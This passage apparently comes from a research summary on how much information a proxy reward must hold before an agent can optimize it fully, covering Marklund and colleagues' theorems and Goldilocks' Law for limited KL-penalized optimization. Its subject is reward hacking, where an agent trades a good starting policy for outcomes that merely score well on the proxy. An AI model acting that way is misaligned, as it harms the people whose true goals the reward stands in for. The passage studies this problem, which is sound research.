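nats of information about the true rewards. The factor 1/p arises because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be reachable. The proof divides the outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which the agent can reach, so the proxy has to identify a safe outcome in nearly every group.

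With q = 1%, v = 90% and p = 0.001, the requirement is about 5,500 bits. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least about 5,500 comparisons. If the unoptimized policy is already safe 90% of the time, fully optimizing against a proxy trained on fewer comparisons makes the outcome worse on average.

This happens even with a posterior-mean proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that replacing a proxy with its posterior mean never makes the agent's result worse, but the replacement doesn't remove the information requirement. Their model differs from Aouad and colleagues' in its starting policy. Aouad and colleagues' reference policy does no better than a random admissible response, so optimization has no initial advantage to remove. In Marklund and colleagues' model, unoptimized policies lead to much better outcomes than a random draw. The proxy doesn't reflect this advantage,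 so the agent gives up a good starting point for an outcome that merely scores well.

Limited optimization can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the policies the agent starts from can differ in true value, then for any positive amount of information there is a proxy and a KL penalty with which the agent does better than the best unoptimized policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof uses a proxy equal to the scaled-down true reward plus independent normal noise, so weak tilting raises the average true value.

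If a proxy of this kind has too little information for full optimization, the curve therefore rises at first and, if tilting can reach the policy that maximizes the proxy, ends below its starting value. The theorems don't determine where the curve peaks or its shape in between. Marklund and colleagues also extend the information requirement to clusters of outcomes with equal rewards, where one label can give the agent information about a whole cluster. The requirement then depends on the probability of reaching a cluster instead of a single outcome, but rewards in different clusters are still independent, so labels from one cluster don't help a proxy predict rewards in another.
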